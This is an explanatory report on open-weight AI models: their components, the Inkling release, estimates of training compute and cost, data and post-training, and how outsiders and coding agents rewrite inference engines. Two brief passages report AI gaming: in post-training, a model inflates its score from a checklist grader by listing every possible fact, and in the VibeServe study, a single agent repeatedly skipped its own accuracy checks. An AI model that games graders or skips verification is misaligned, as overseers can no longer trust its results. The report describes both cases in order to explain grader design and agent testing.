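# How open weights make it easier to run, fine-tune and reproduce AI models

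## What an open-weight release contains

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's output for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machines and change it by training it further, without paying for the original training. The release does not necessarily include the data or programs used to produce the model, which causes much of the confusion over what "open" means in AI.

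### How a language model works

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. A program called the tokenizer cuts the input into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model carries these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, most of it multiplication by the weights, and ends with one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities: if z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

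p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. After "Water freezes at zero degrees", a good model gives "Celsius" a high probability and "banana" next to none. The program running the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the token after that. Running a trained model in this way to get output is inference. It uses the weights and leaves them as they were.

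Training changes a model's weights. In pretraining, the long first stage, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of general data and at each position compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. The error is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. An algorithm then works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves all of them a little. Bengio and colleagues describe this stage as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

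Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but follows instructions poorly. The developer therefore adds a second, shorter stage called post-training, which uses example answers and rewards for good outputs to teach the model to follow instructions, reason and refuse some requests. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, for instance on a large collection of radiological images. Anyone who has the weights can do it, or can use a service that does it for them. Mathematically, an outsider's further training is the same kind of process as the developer's, because both adjust the model's existing weights.

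### Inkling

On 15 July 2026, the US company Thinking Machines Lab announced its first open-weight model in *Inkling* (2026). The model has 975 billion parameters, but only 41 billion are active for each token because Inkling is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses among them. *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts the files, gives the number of experts as 256. The router picks six of them for each token, and two further shared experts are always active. Each token therefore uses about 4 percent of the weights (41/975), but the selection changes from token to token, so whoever runs the model has to keep all 975 billion available.

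Thinking Machines Lab pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, and the model can take in up to a million tokens at once. It is released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material, including commercially (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026). The company says Inkling is not the strongest model available, open or closed. It recommends the model as a base for customization, which customers can do on Tinker, a fine-tuning service the company sells access to. A smaller model, Inkling-Small, followed on 30 July, with 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling-Small*, 2026).

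### The parts a developer can publish or withhold

Ordinary software is mostly open once its source code is published, but an AI model has several parts, and its developer can publish any of them without the others. The definitions below follow *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), except for the tokenizer, which has no separate entry in that paper.

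| Part | What it is | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Code for the model's structure: its layers, their connections, its inputs and outputs | Alone, learn how to train similar models; with the weights, run or fine-tune this one |
| Weights | The numerical values that specify how input becomes output | Alone, nothing; with the architecture, run or fine-tune the model at very low computing cost |
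| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and rules that turn text into numbered tokens | Give the model text in the numbering that its weights fit |
| Inference code | The program that, given weights and architecture, runs the model | Get output, and see how to run the model efficiently |
| Training code | The program that defines the architecture and adjusts the weights in training | Train the same design from scratch, given data and compute |
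| Training data | The material for training and testing the model | Study what went into the model; with architecture and training code, train it again |

The entry for the weights is "alone, nothing" because a weight file is a very long series of numbers, and without the architecture nobody knows which number multiplies what. In practice, the files label each block of numbers with a name and a shape, which reveals much of the design. The tokenizer matters for a similar reason. If token 4,217 stood for "river" during training and a different tokenizer assigns that number to "seven", the output will be nonsense. Inference code is the least critical item, since outsiders can write their own.

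The weights are the expensive part to produce, as an early case shows. When Meta introduced its first LLaMA model in 2023, it published the code but gave the weights only to researchers it approved individually. An outsider with the code could in principle have trained the model, but Seger and colleagues observe that only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups had the computing resources to train frontier models. Someone leaked the weights a week after Meta introduced the model. From then on, outsiders could get the model by copying a file, without Meta's data or computers.

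Developers may also publish smaller items. Hyperparameters are settings such as the number of layers, and publishing good values spares others an expensive search. Snapshots of the weights from the middle of training let outsiders run or fine-tune a partly trained model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists further datasets and code, and distinguishes a model from the system around it. A chatbot is a system that may add an interface, standing instructions and a moderation filter to the model. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model, including any tendency to refuse certain requests that post-training gave it, but not a filter that runs on the company's servers.

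All the parts needed to use Inkling are public. Hugging Face hosts the weights in two versions, one with 16 bits per weight and one quantized to fewer bits to save memory. Four widely used inference programs could run the model on the day of release. The architecture is public in enough detail that the researcher Raschka, in *inkling architecture benchmark notes*, could identify its less common features, such as short convolutions (operations that mix neighbouring tokens) inside every block. Much less is public about the training data. Willison found the model card, which describes the model, much shorter than US laboratories usually provide, and the separate document on training data even shorter, "with almost nothing of interest in it".

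### What developers usually withhold

Inkling is typical in this respect. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 language-model releases against 24 pretraining requirements from an existing transparency index. They classed 27 of the releases as open-weight and 14 as open-source. None of the open-weight releases gave access to training code or enough information about the data for others to replicate it, while all 14 open-source releases met both requirements. Twenty-three of the open-weight releases stated how much data they used, but only one met the requirement to name its main public datasets.

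The average score was 5.2 out of 24 for open-weight releases and 16.1 for open-source ones. Islam and Zaman warn against reading much into this difference, since access to code and data helped decide which group a release went into. Their sample also leans towards developers who write technical reports, so disclosure across all releases may well be worse. Disclosure is not improving with time. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family and rose in six. The Chinese developer DeepSeek went from 6 for its early models to 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

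Users have moved in the same direction. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face. Models with disclosed, available training data accounted for 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because automatic software fetches some models repeatedly. To limit this effect, the study counts each user at most once a day per model. A drop this large is unlikely to be an artefact.

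The missing material matters very little for running or fine-tuning a model, because neither requires the original training data or code. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to repeat the training, or to find out whether a model did well on a test because the test questions were in its training data. "Reproducing" a model therefore has two senses that are easy to confuse. It can mean copying the model, which takes only a download, or training it again from scratch, which requires everything that open-weight developers tend to withhold.

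### Open-weight, open-source and API access

Open-source is a stricter standard than open-weight. Open-source software, by a definition dating from 1998, is software whose source code anyone may view, use, modify and distribute. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, has since written one for AI that requires more than weights. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a reason for requiring more: the freedom to study a model plausibly includes understanding the data and procedures behind it, which weights alone do not provide.

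It is unclear what counts as the "source" of a model. In software, programmers edit the source code, and the running program follows from it. Basdevant and colleagues ask whether the equivalent in a model is the dataset or the model itself. The answer depends on the change someone wants to make. Removing a document from the training material requires the dataset, because there is no simple way to take the document's influence out of finished weights. To make a model write better Estonian, a developer can edit the weights directly through fine-tuning. An open-weight release therefore withholds the dataset but provides the weights, which are the "source" that matters for modification. Usage also varies. Seger and colleagues write "open-source" for any model whose architecture and weights are public, which is what "open-weight" means here.

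The more common alternative to publishing weights is an API, a service through which users send requests to a model on its operator's computers and receive output without getting access to the weights. Some operators also offer fine-tuning through the API, and Seger and colleagues point out that the operator can then inspect the data a customer submits. In 2024, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained that publishing the weights lets users adapt the model in ways the developer didn't anticipate and run it on their own hardware, without sending confidential data to anyone. The developer can then no longer see what users do with the model or stop them, since removing the files from a website doesn't affect the copies people already have.

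A developer can first offer a model as a service and release its weights later. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), published on 5 November, announced that Inkling's successor was available through Tinker with closed weights, and that the weights would be released under Apache 2.0 the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. This order makes sense because release is irreversible, as the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) conceded in July, while access through a service can be restricted or ended if testers find something alarming.

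### The capability barrier

The effect of a release depends on the task. The capability barrier for a task is the compute, data, money, code and skill that an actor needs to carry it out. These overlap, because money can rent computers and hire skilled people, but they are worth separating because a release affects some much more than others.

Someone who wants a model of Inkling's quality that answers in the style of a particular law firm could train one from scratch or start from Inkling's weights. Training from scratch would require roughly 45 trillion tokens of data, a training run far too expensive for most organisations, working training code, and a team that knows how to keep such a run from failing. Starting from the weights requires examples of the firm's writing, a fine-tuning program, rented hardware and some competence. More generally, the central claim about open weights is that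 a release removes the largest cost, pretraining, and leaves smaller ones in place. NTIA reached a similar view, writing that open weights significantly lower "the barrier of entry to fine-tune models for both beneficial and harmful purposes".

Using an open-weight model can still take considerable hardware. At 16 bits each, Inkling's weights fill about two terabytes of memory, more than any ordinary computer has. Basdevant and colleagues stress that adapting large models can still take a substantial investment in chips, so openness alone does not spread power evenly. Seger and colleagues judged in 2023 that the knowledge from one graduate course in machine learning would be enough for fine-tuning, though practical experience helps when training goes wrong. Fine-tuning probably takes less skill now. For its launch, Thinking Machines Lab had Inkling fine-tune itself into a model that never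 uses the letter "e". Inkling generated the training data, wrote the fine-tuning job, ran it on Tinker and evaluated the result. The company chose this showcase, and Tinker handled the hardware, but a novice would otherwise have needed help writing the code and preparing the data.

An open-weight release does little for someone whose task does not start from the released model, such as a researcher who needs to know exactly what a model learned from. Like open weights, an API spares its users the cost of pretraining, and it also spares them the cost of hardware. For ordinary purposes, a hosted model may well be easier to use than a downloaded one. But for a purpose that the operator would refuse to serve, an API user has to deceive or evade the operator, while someone who has the weights needs only the hardware, data and skill.

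## Why training takes most of the compute and data

A rough estimate of the compute used to pretrain a language model requires only two published numbers, the number of parameters active for each token and the number of tokens the developer trained on. The estimate is in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication.

### Operations per token

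When a model processes a token, the program multiplies each active weight by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running total. This forward pass, which produces the scores for the next token, therefore takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, one for the multiplication and one for the addition. Inference consists entirely of forward passes.

Training needs a backward pass as well. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, with two calculations for every weight. One multiplies the weight by the error signal from the layer above, which gives the signal for the layer below. The other multiplies the error signal by the weight's original input, which gives the direction in which to move the weight. Each again takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass costs 4 FLOP per parameter and training costs 6 in all. Epoch AI's *Estimation*,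 the method guide of a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, uses the same ratio of one to two between the passes. If N is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens the model later reads and writes in use, then

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × T.

For Inkling, N is 41 billion and D is 45 trillion, which gives

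6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Inkling's images and audio pass through a light embedding layer and then through the same network as the text, so the rule applies to them too. A conventional model with all 975 billion parameters active would have needed 24 times as much compute for the same data, about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This saving is the main reason for a developer with a limited budget to choose a mixture-of-experts design.

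The result is an estimate from published sizes, and the company has not confirmed it. The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. Inkling reduces this work because five out of six layers compare a token only with nearby tokens. The rule also leaves out everything outside the pretraining run, including post-training, experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI allows a factor of three either way even for its most confident entries, which here would mean a range of about 4 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

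Epoch AI lists the original GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, among the models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The first model it put above 10^26 was Grok-3, released in February 2025. Inkling's pretraining therefore used comparable compute to the largest runs of three years earlier, and much less than the largest since. Developers train at this scale because more compute improves performance, which *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) counts among the best-supported findings in machine learning, although the compute needed to match an older model keeps falling.

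Using the model takes far less compute than pretraining it. Each token takes 2 × 41 billion, or 82 billion, FLOP, so a million tokens, about as much text as several long novels, take 8.2 × 10^16 FLOP. Pretraining took about 135 million times as much.

### From operations to dollars

Nvidia's H100, a common chip for AI work, can carry out at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Training runs fall well short of this, because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent of the peak as typical for large runs. Assuming 40 percent, or about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, Inkling's pretraining comes to

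(1.1 × 10^25) / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 7.7 million chip-hours.

One chip would need almost 880 years for this, and 10,000 chips about 32 days.

The assumed speed is slightly high but not unreasonable, judging by an older model, DeepSeek's V3. Its technical report, from December 2024, gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule above, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.4 × 10^14 per second for each chip. DeepSeek used the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections, and did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which is faster. At DeepSeek's speed, Inkling would have taken 9 million chip-hours instead of 7.7 million.

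The price of a chip-hour is less stable than the physics. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, worked with lower prices, $1.50 to $3.00, and also with a lower utilization, 15 to 35 percent. The cost of Inkling's pretraining under these assumptions would be:

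| Assumptions | Useful share of peak speed | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction price, October 2026 | 40% | $2.74 | 7.7 million | $21 million |
| Advertised price, October 2026 | 40% | $3.53 | 7.7 million | $27 million |
| Denain and Wu, cheapest case | 35% | $1.50 | 8.9 million | $13 million |
| Denain and Wu, dearest case | 15% | $3.00 | 20.7 million | $62 million |

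All of these figures are conversions, because Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling on Nvidia's newer GB300 systems. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied rental price of the B300, a chip of the same generation, at $10.85 an hour in late November. At that price, the bill comes to $21 million only if a B300 does about four times as much useful work per hour as an H100. The company may also have paid less than current prices, since chips were cheaper when it was preparing the model. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

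Multiplying hours by an hourly price also assumes that somebody will rent out 10,000 chips for exactly 32 days, which hardly any provider would do in early 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or similar chips, half the providers it asked had sold out, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Most large providers prefer contracts of a year or longer. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* assumes that the customer pays 25 percent in advance on contracts of three months or more. On those terms, renting 10,000 H100s for a year at the March price would cost about $206 million, with about $51 million due up front. Unlike a company with other uses for the chips, a newcomer who wants a single model can't spread that cost over many projects.

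By contrast, generating a million tokens with Inkling would take about three and a half minutes on one chip at the speed assumed for training, which would cost 16 cents at $2.74 an hour. That estimate is too low, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. At 5 percent of peak speed, the same million tokens would take just under half an hour and cost about $1.26. The price customers pay for tokens does not simply follow the price of chips. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions in 2026.

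### Experiments, failed runs and staff

DeepSeek's report also contains the best-known published training cost, and probably the most misunderstood. DeepSeek reported that all of V3's training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Much news coverage in January 2025 treated this as the price of building the model, although DeepSeek had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Before a developer commits thousands of chips to a final run, it must choose the architecture, the mixture of data and dozens of training settings, largely by training smaller models and seeing which do best. Some of these runs fail, and others produce models that the developer never releases.

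Denain and Wu estimated how much this adds. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed how much they had spent on computing for research when they went public in January 2026. Both companies had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the FLOP in each final run, including post-training, convert it into dollars as above, and compare the total with the disclosed spending. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate of its 2024 spending.

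| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12 percent. The figures also measure spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of operations than of spending. Still, three companies of very different sizes all spent less than a quarter of their research computing budgets on the runs that produced their released models.

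If the same shares held for Inkling, a final run of $21 million would imply $90 million to $220 million of computing for research and development. This is only an illustration, because a company's first model may need more experiments than later ones, or fewer if the company can learn from published work. It helps explain why the *International AI Safety Report* gives a figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system, while calculations for the final run alone give tens of millions.

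Results from Inkling-Small suggest that a better training recipe, developed through experiments, can make up for much of a model's smaller size in reasoning, but less in recalling facts. Inkling-Small has less than a third of Inkling's active parameters, but Thinking Machines Lab improved the pretraining data and recipe before training it. In preview tests, it scored 88.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 87.2 percent for Inkling, and the two did about equally well on several other reasoning tests. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests factual recall, Inkling-Small scored only 20.9 percent, against 43.9 percent for Inkling.

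Salaries add to these costs. Thinking Machines Lab has not published its payroll, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company raised $2 billion in 2025, before it had released a model. That money also had to pay for Tinker and other research, so it doesn't show what Inkling cost, but it gives an idea of the funding behind a serious attempt to train a large model from scratch.

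### Collecting the data

Forty-five trillion tokens equals 300 million novels of 150,000 tokens each, more than a developer can buy in one place. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), the form that Willison found so bare, still gives some idea of the work involved. The company ticked the largest box in every category, for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

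Inkling's training data came partly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and other public datasets. Crawlers, which are programs that download pages automatically, collected web pages, PDFs, academic papers and code in 2025 and 2026. The company licensed some text and images from rights holders or their representatives, and acquired more text and images, along with audio and video, from other third parties. AI models generated synthetic text and images, and outside experts and vendors supplied specialised datasets, for example on safety. The form lists no prices, so the cost of the data is unknown.

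Raw web text is poor training material because the same article can appear on hundreds of sites, and many pages consist mostly of menus, advertisements or machine-made filler. Training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter for every token, whether or not that token improves the model, so developers remove duplicates and junk first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* describes both steps in general terms, and its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also mentions filtering for safety. Neither explains how the filters work or how much they removed, so another developer starting from the same crawl could filter it differently and end up with a different dataset.

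Copyright makes training data harder to share. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that some of the material it acquired may be protected by intellectual property law. A developer who publishes such a dataset risks legal trouble, and public collections such as the Pile have already been the subject of takedown notices under US copyright law. More websites now block AI crawlers, so a newcomer may not be able to collect what an earlier developer could.

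### Post-training and the growing share of reinforcement learning

Post-training uses far fewer tokens, but they take more effort to make. Thinking Machines Lab began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Other open-weight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, generated the examples. This step took a small fraction of the post-training compute. Most of the rest went to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

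The data for this training consists of tasks that can be scored reliably. Math problems with known answers are easy to score, and so are programs that either pass their tests or fail. Open-ended questions are much harder. For these, Thinking Machines Lab first used a grader that checked each response against a list of things a good answer should contain. A model can get an undeserved high score from such a grader by including every fact that might be on the list, so the company added a second grader that searches the web to check each claim and lowers the score for claims that do not hold up.

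To teach Inkling to forecast, the company collected real-world questions whose outcomes had become known and scored the model's probabilities with proper scoring rules. These are formulas under which a forecaster does best by giving its honest estimate. The Brier score is a common example. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening and the forecast is q, the expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q²,

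which is smallest when q is exactly 0.7. The formula is simple, but somebody still has to assemble thousands of resolved questions and make sure that the answers do not leak into the model's input.

Reinforcement learning now takes a larger share of training than it did two years ago. Of the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, all of post-training took 5,000, or 0.2 percent. Thinking Machines Lab ran more than 30 million rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, but has not said how Inkling's compute divided between the two stages. The number of rollouts does allow a rough estimate. Writing a token costs 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it costs another 6, so each token in a rollout costs 8. If the average rollout had 20,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be

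8 × (41 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^6) × 20,000 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP,

or just under 2 percent of pretraining. With 100,000 tokens per rollout it would be 9 percent. To match pretraining, the average rollout would have to run to 1.1 million tokens, which is more than Inkling can handle at once. Pretraining almost certainly remained the larger part in operations, even allowing for the models that did the grading.

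Pretraining and reinforcement learning are closer in chip time, because reinforcement learning consists largely of writing text. Denain and Wu assume that it uses only 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, and in their appendix only 1 to 10 percent. If Inkling's reinforcement learning ran at a quarter of the efficiency of its pretraining, the 9 percent would become more than a third of pretraining's chip-hours. The share could well grow further. Inkling's score on a set of reasoning tests rose by about the same number of points with every doubling of reinforcement learning, so steady progress requires ever larger runs. The company says it will increase compute for all stages in future models.

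The split makes no difference to the price for someone who downloads the model. Reinforcement learning changes the same weights that pretraining produced, so the released file contains the result of both. For example, Inkling's adjustable effort comes from reinforcement learning, during which the company varied the stated effort level and the penalty for each token used, and the model learned to write more or less before answering. Anyone with the weights can use this setting without having the tasks or graders used to train it. They would need their own tasks and graders only to train the model further with reinforcement learning, since fine-tuning on example answers requires neither.

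### When inference costs more than training

Inference can eventually use more compute than training, because a developer trains a model once but people may use it billions of times. By the two rules above, inference overtakes pretraining when 2 × N × T exceeds 6 × N × D, that is, when the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training. For Inkling, this happens at 135 trillion tokens. A service with a hundred million users who each go through 10,000 tokens a day would reach that total in about four and a half months.

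The objection is correct about the total, which matters a great deal to a company that serves a model to the public. But the total does not make a model easier to create. The developer has to pay for all of the training before anyone can use the model, and does not get the money back if the model turns out badly. Users pay for inference as they need it, and each pays only for their own share. If the law firm from the previous section ran Inkling on 10 million tokens every day for a year, it would use about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/37,000 of the compute used for pretraining.

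Heavy use also gives developers a reason to spend more on training. A smaller model trained on more data can match a larger one on some tasks, and it costs less to run per token. For a company that expects to process trillions of tokens, the savings cover the cost of the extra training. If the company publishes the weights, others can run the cheaper model without paying for that training.

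## Running a model without the developer's code

People who download a model's weights do not have to use the developer's inference engine, the program that runs the model. The model's architecture determines the calculations, so any program that performs them correctly will produce nearly the same output.

### From the weight file to the next token

An engine first reads a small configuration file, which lists the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and similar settings. It then loads the weights block by block, using each block's name to determine where it belongs in the calculation.

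The engine first puts the user's message into the chat template, the fixed layout of the conversations the model learned from in post-training. In this layout, special marker tokens separate the user's messages from the model's answers. The tokenizer then turns the formatted text into numbers, one for each token. For each token, the engine looks up a row of several thousand numbers in a table of weights. These numbers represent the token inside the model, and every layer changes them.

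Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into later ones. The engine multiplies each token's list by three blocks of weights to get three new lists, a query q, a key k and a value v. For token i and every token j up to and including i, it calculates the score

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d,

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and d is the length of the lists. The exponential formula that turns output scores into probabilities also turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. The result for token i is the average of the values v(j), weighted by the shares. In "The dog slept because it was tired", a large share for "dog" when the engine processes "it" brings information about the dog into the list for "it".

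The other part of a layer, the feed-forward calculation, works on each token separately. The engine multiplies the token's list of numbers by a block of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by another block. In a mixture of experts such as Inkling, the router chooses which experts to use for this calculation.

After the last layer, one more multiplication gives a score for each possible next token. The engine converts these scores to probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random, or it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The cycle repeats until the model produces the marker for the end of an answer. Most engines keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them.

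### Why a rewrite gives nearly the same output

These steps don't depend on the programming language or the chip. The architecture determines which multiplications to do, and the weights are the numbers to multiply by. Two correct engines would therefore give identical probabilities if computers calculated with unlimited precision.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only eight binary digits of precision, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s together first, and then adding the result to 256, gives 258. Chips usually add in a more precise format and round afterwards, which makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

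*Write Once, Run Everywhere* (2026) introduces Axon, a language for describing a model's architecture once and generating code for several software frameworks from that description. The code generated for MLX, Apple's framework, matched the reference versions of all 21 models tested at 32-bit precision. In BF16, a less precise 16-bit format, five of the 21 did not match. Rounding is a much more likely cause than a mathematical mistake, since the same descriptions had passed at 32 bits.

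When two tokens are almost equally probable, small differences can lead one engine to pick "big" and the other "large". The texts then diverge, though neither engine is wrong, so comparing finished texts is a poor test of a rewrite. A better test is to give both engines the same text and compare their probabilities at every position. If the reference engine gives "Celsius" a probability of 0.93 and the rewrite gives 0.928, rounding can explain the difference. If the rewrite gives 0.6, it almost certainly contains a mistake, even though it would still print "Celsius".

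Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that outsiders can easily write inference code, that even a language model such as ChatGPT can generate it, and that the code need not match the developer's own. The last claim follows from the mathematics. The first two are empirical, and there is now a good deal of evidence on both.

### llama.cpp and the LLaMA leak

On 10 March 2023, soon after LLaMA's weights leaked, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a C and C++ program for running the model. Meta's inference code was already public, but it relied on a large software framework and was meant for powerful graphics chips. Llama.cpp needed no other software and could run on an ordinary processor.

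llama.cpp contained no weights, and the leaked files contained no program. Together they let people run LLaMA on their own laptops. Keeping the inference code secret would have made little difference, because the design was public and Gerganov rewrote the code anyway. Seger and colleagues expected more leaks of this kind, since weight files were usually smaller than 256 gigabytes and people could share them without leaving a trace.

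The rewrite was quick partly because Gerganov had started GGML, a library for the underlying arithmetic, in September 2022 and had already used it for an engine that ran OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper. Gerganov and volunteers later extended llama.cpp to many other models and chips. Popular programs for running models at home, such as Ollama and LM Studio, use it as their core.

In August 2023, the project introduced a file format called GGUF, which made it easier to support new architectures without breaking older files. A GGUF file starts with a version number and a list of settings, including the name of the architecture, the maximum length of text and the tokenizer's vocabulary. It then lists the name, dimensions, number format and position in the file of each block of weights. The block "blk.0.ffn_gate.weight", for example, belongs to the feed-forward part of the first layer.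 The weights themselves come last and can be quantized.

A single file replaces a folder of weights, settings and tokenizer data, which makes models much easier to share. However, the file contains the name of the architecture but not its mathematics, so a file labelled "llama" is useful only with an engine that already includes code for that architecture.

### Inkling on four engines

The four engines that could run Inkling on its release day have separate code. Transformers, Hugging Face's general library, is convenient for research and is often the reference for other engines. SGLang and vLLM are built to serve many users at once, and llama.cpp ran quantized versions on more limited hardware. SGLang's developers wrote their own implementation of the model, which Hugging Face counted among the fastest ways to run Inkling at release. vLLM users needed a preview build at first.

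This shows that Inkling does not depend on any one program. It is weaker evidence that the code can be rewritten quickly, because the engines' developers must have started before the public could download the files. An outsider with only the published material may need longer.

### Engines written by AI agents

In 2026, programmers began to use coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs, to produce whole engines for running models. Dan Woods wanted to run Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a laptop whose 48 gigabytes of memory could hold only a fraction of it. Willison (2026) described in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* how Woods gave the agent Claude Code an Apple research paper on reading weights from storage as needed. The agent ran 90 experiments and wrote the code. According to *Flashchat*,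 the project's documentation, the work took 24 hours. The engine had about 7,000 lines of code, plus 1,200 lines for the laptop's graphics chip, and generated 4.36 tokens per second.

It is less clear how faithfully the engine runs the model. *Flashchat* rates the output "excellent" but does not compare the engine's probabilities with those of a reference engine, and Willison found the description of the quality tests "quite thin". The engine also uses four experts per token where Qwen3.5 normally uses ten, which changes the calculation itself. An earlier version with 2-bit experts produced faulty quotation marks in the structured text that a model writes to call other programs, but this fault went away with 4 bits.

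Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the database Redis, tested a similar engine, DwarfStar 4, more carefully. It was first written for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project's repository to 6 May 2026. Writing as antirez, Sanfilippo said that building the engine in one week would have been impossible without OpenAI's GPT 5.5, but that directing the model still took skill. *DwarfStar*, the project's documentation, credits people with leading the ideas, testing and debugging. It also credits llama.cpp, which was largely written by hand, as an essential reference and the source of some adapted code.

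To check the DwarfStar engine, its developers recorded short and long continuations from DeepSeek's official API, using greedy decoding, along with as many of the most probable alternatives at each step as the API provides. Their tests compare the engine's output with these recordings, so a mistake in the tokenizer, the chat template or the attention calculation appears within a few tokens. This requires only ordinary access to a service running the same model, not DeepSeek's internal code.

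Experienced programmers guided both projects. *VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) left more of the work to agents. One agent plans the next change, another writes it, a third checks its accuracy, and a fourth measures its speed. The agents normally start from an empty code repository, but the user supplies the weights, a slow but accurate reference implementation, and a program that compares the new engine's output with the reference's. The agents also have a library of notes drawn from existing engines. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that existing engines run very efficiently, 60 rounds over 25 hours produced an engine about as fast as vLLM. When a single agent did everything, it repeatedly skipped its own accuracy checks and after 35 hours reached 617 tokens per second, compared with roughly 10,000 for the full system.

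*ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest test, gave 11 AI models eight hours each to build a fast server for each of three open-weight models, starting from a minimal server based on Transformers. Of the 33 servers, 22 passed verification. The six models from Anthropic and OpenAI passed on all three tasks, and all 11 failures came from the other five models, all by Chinese developers.

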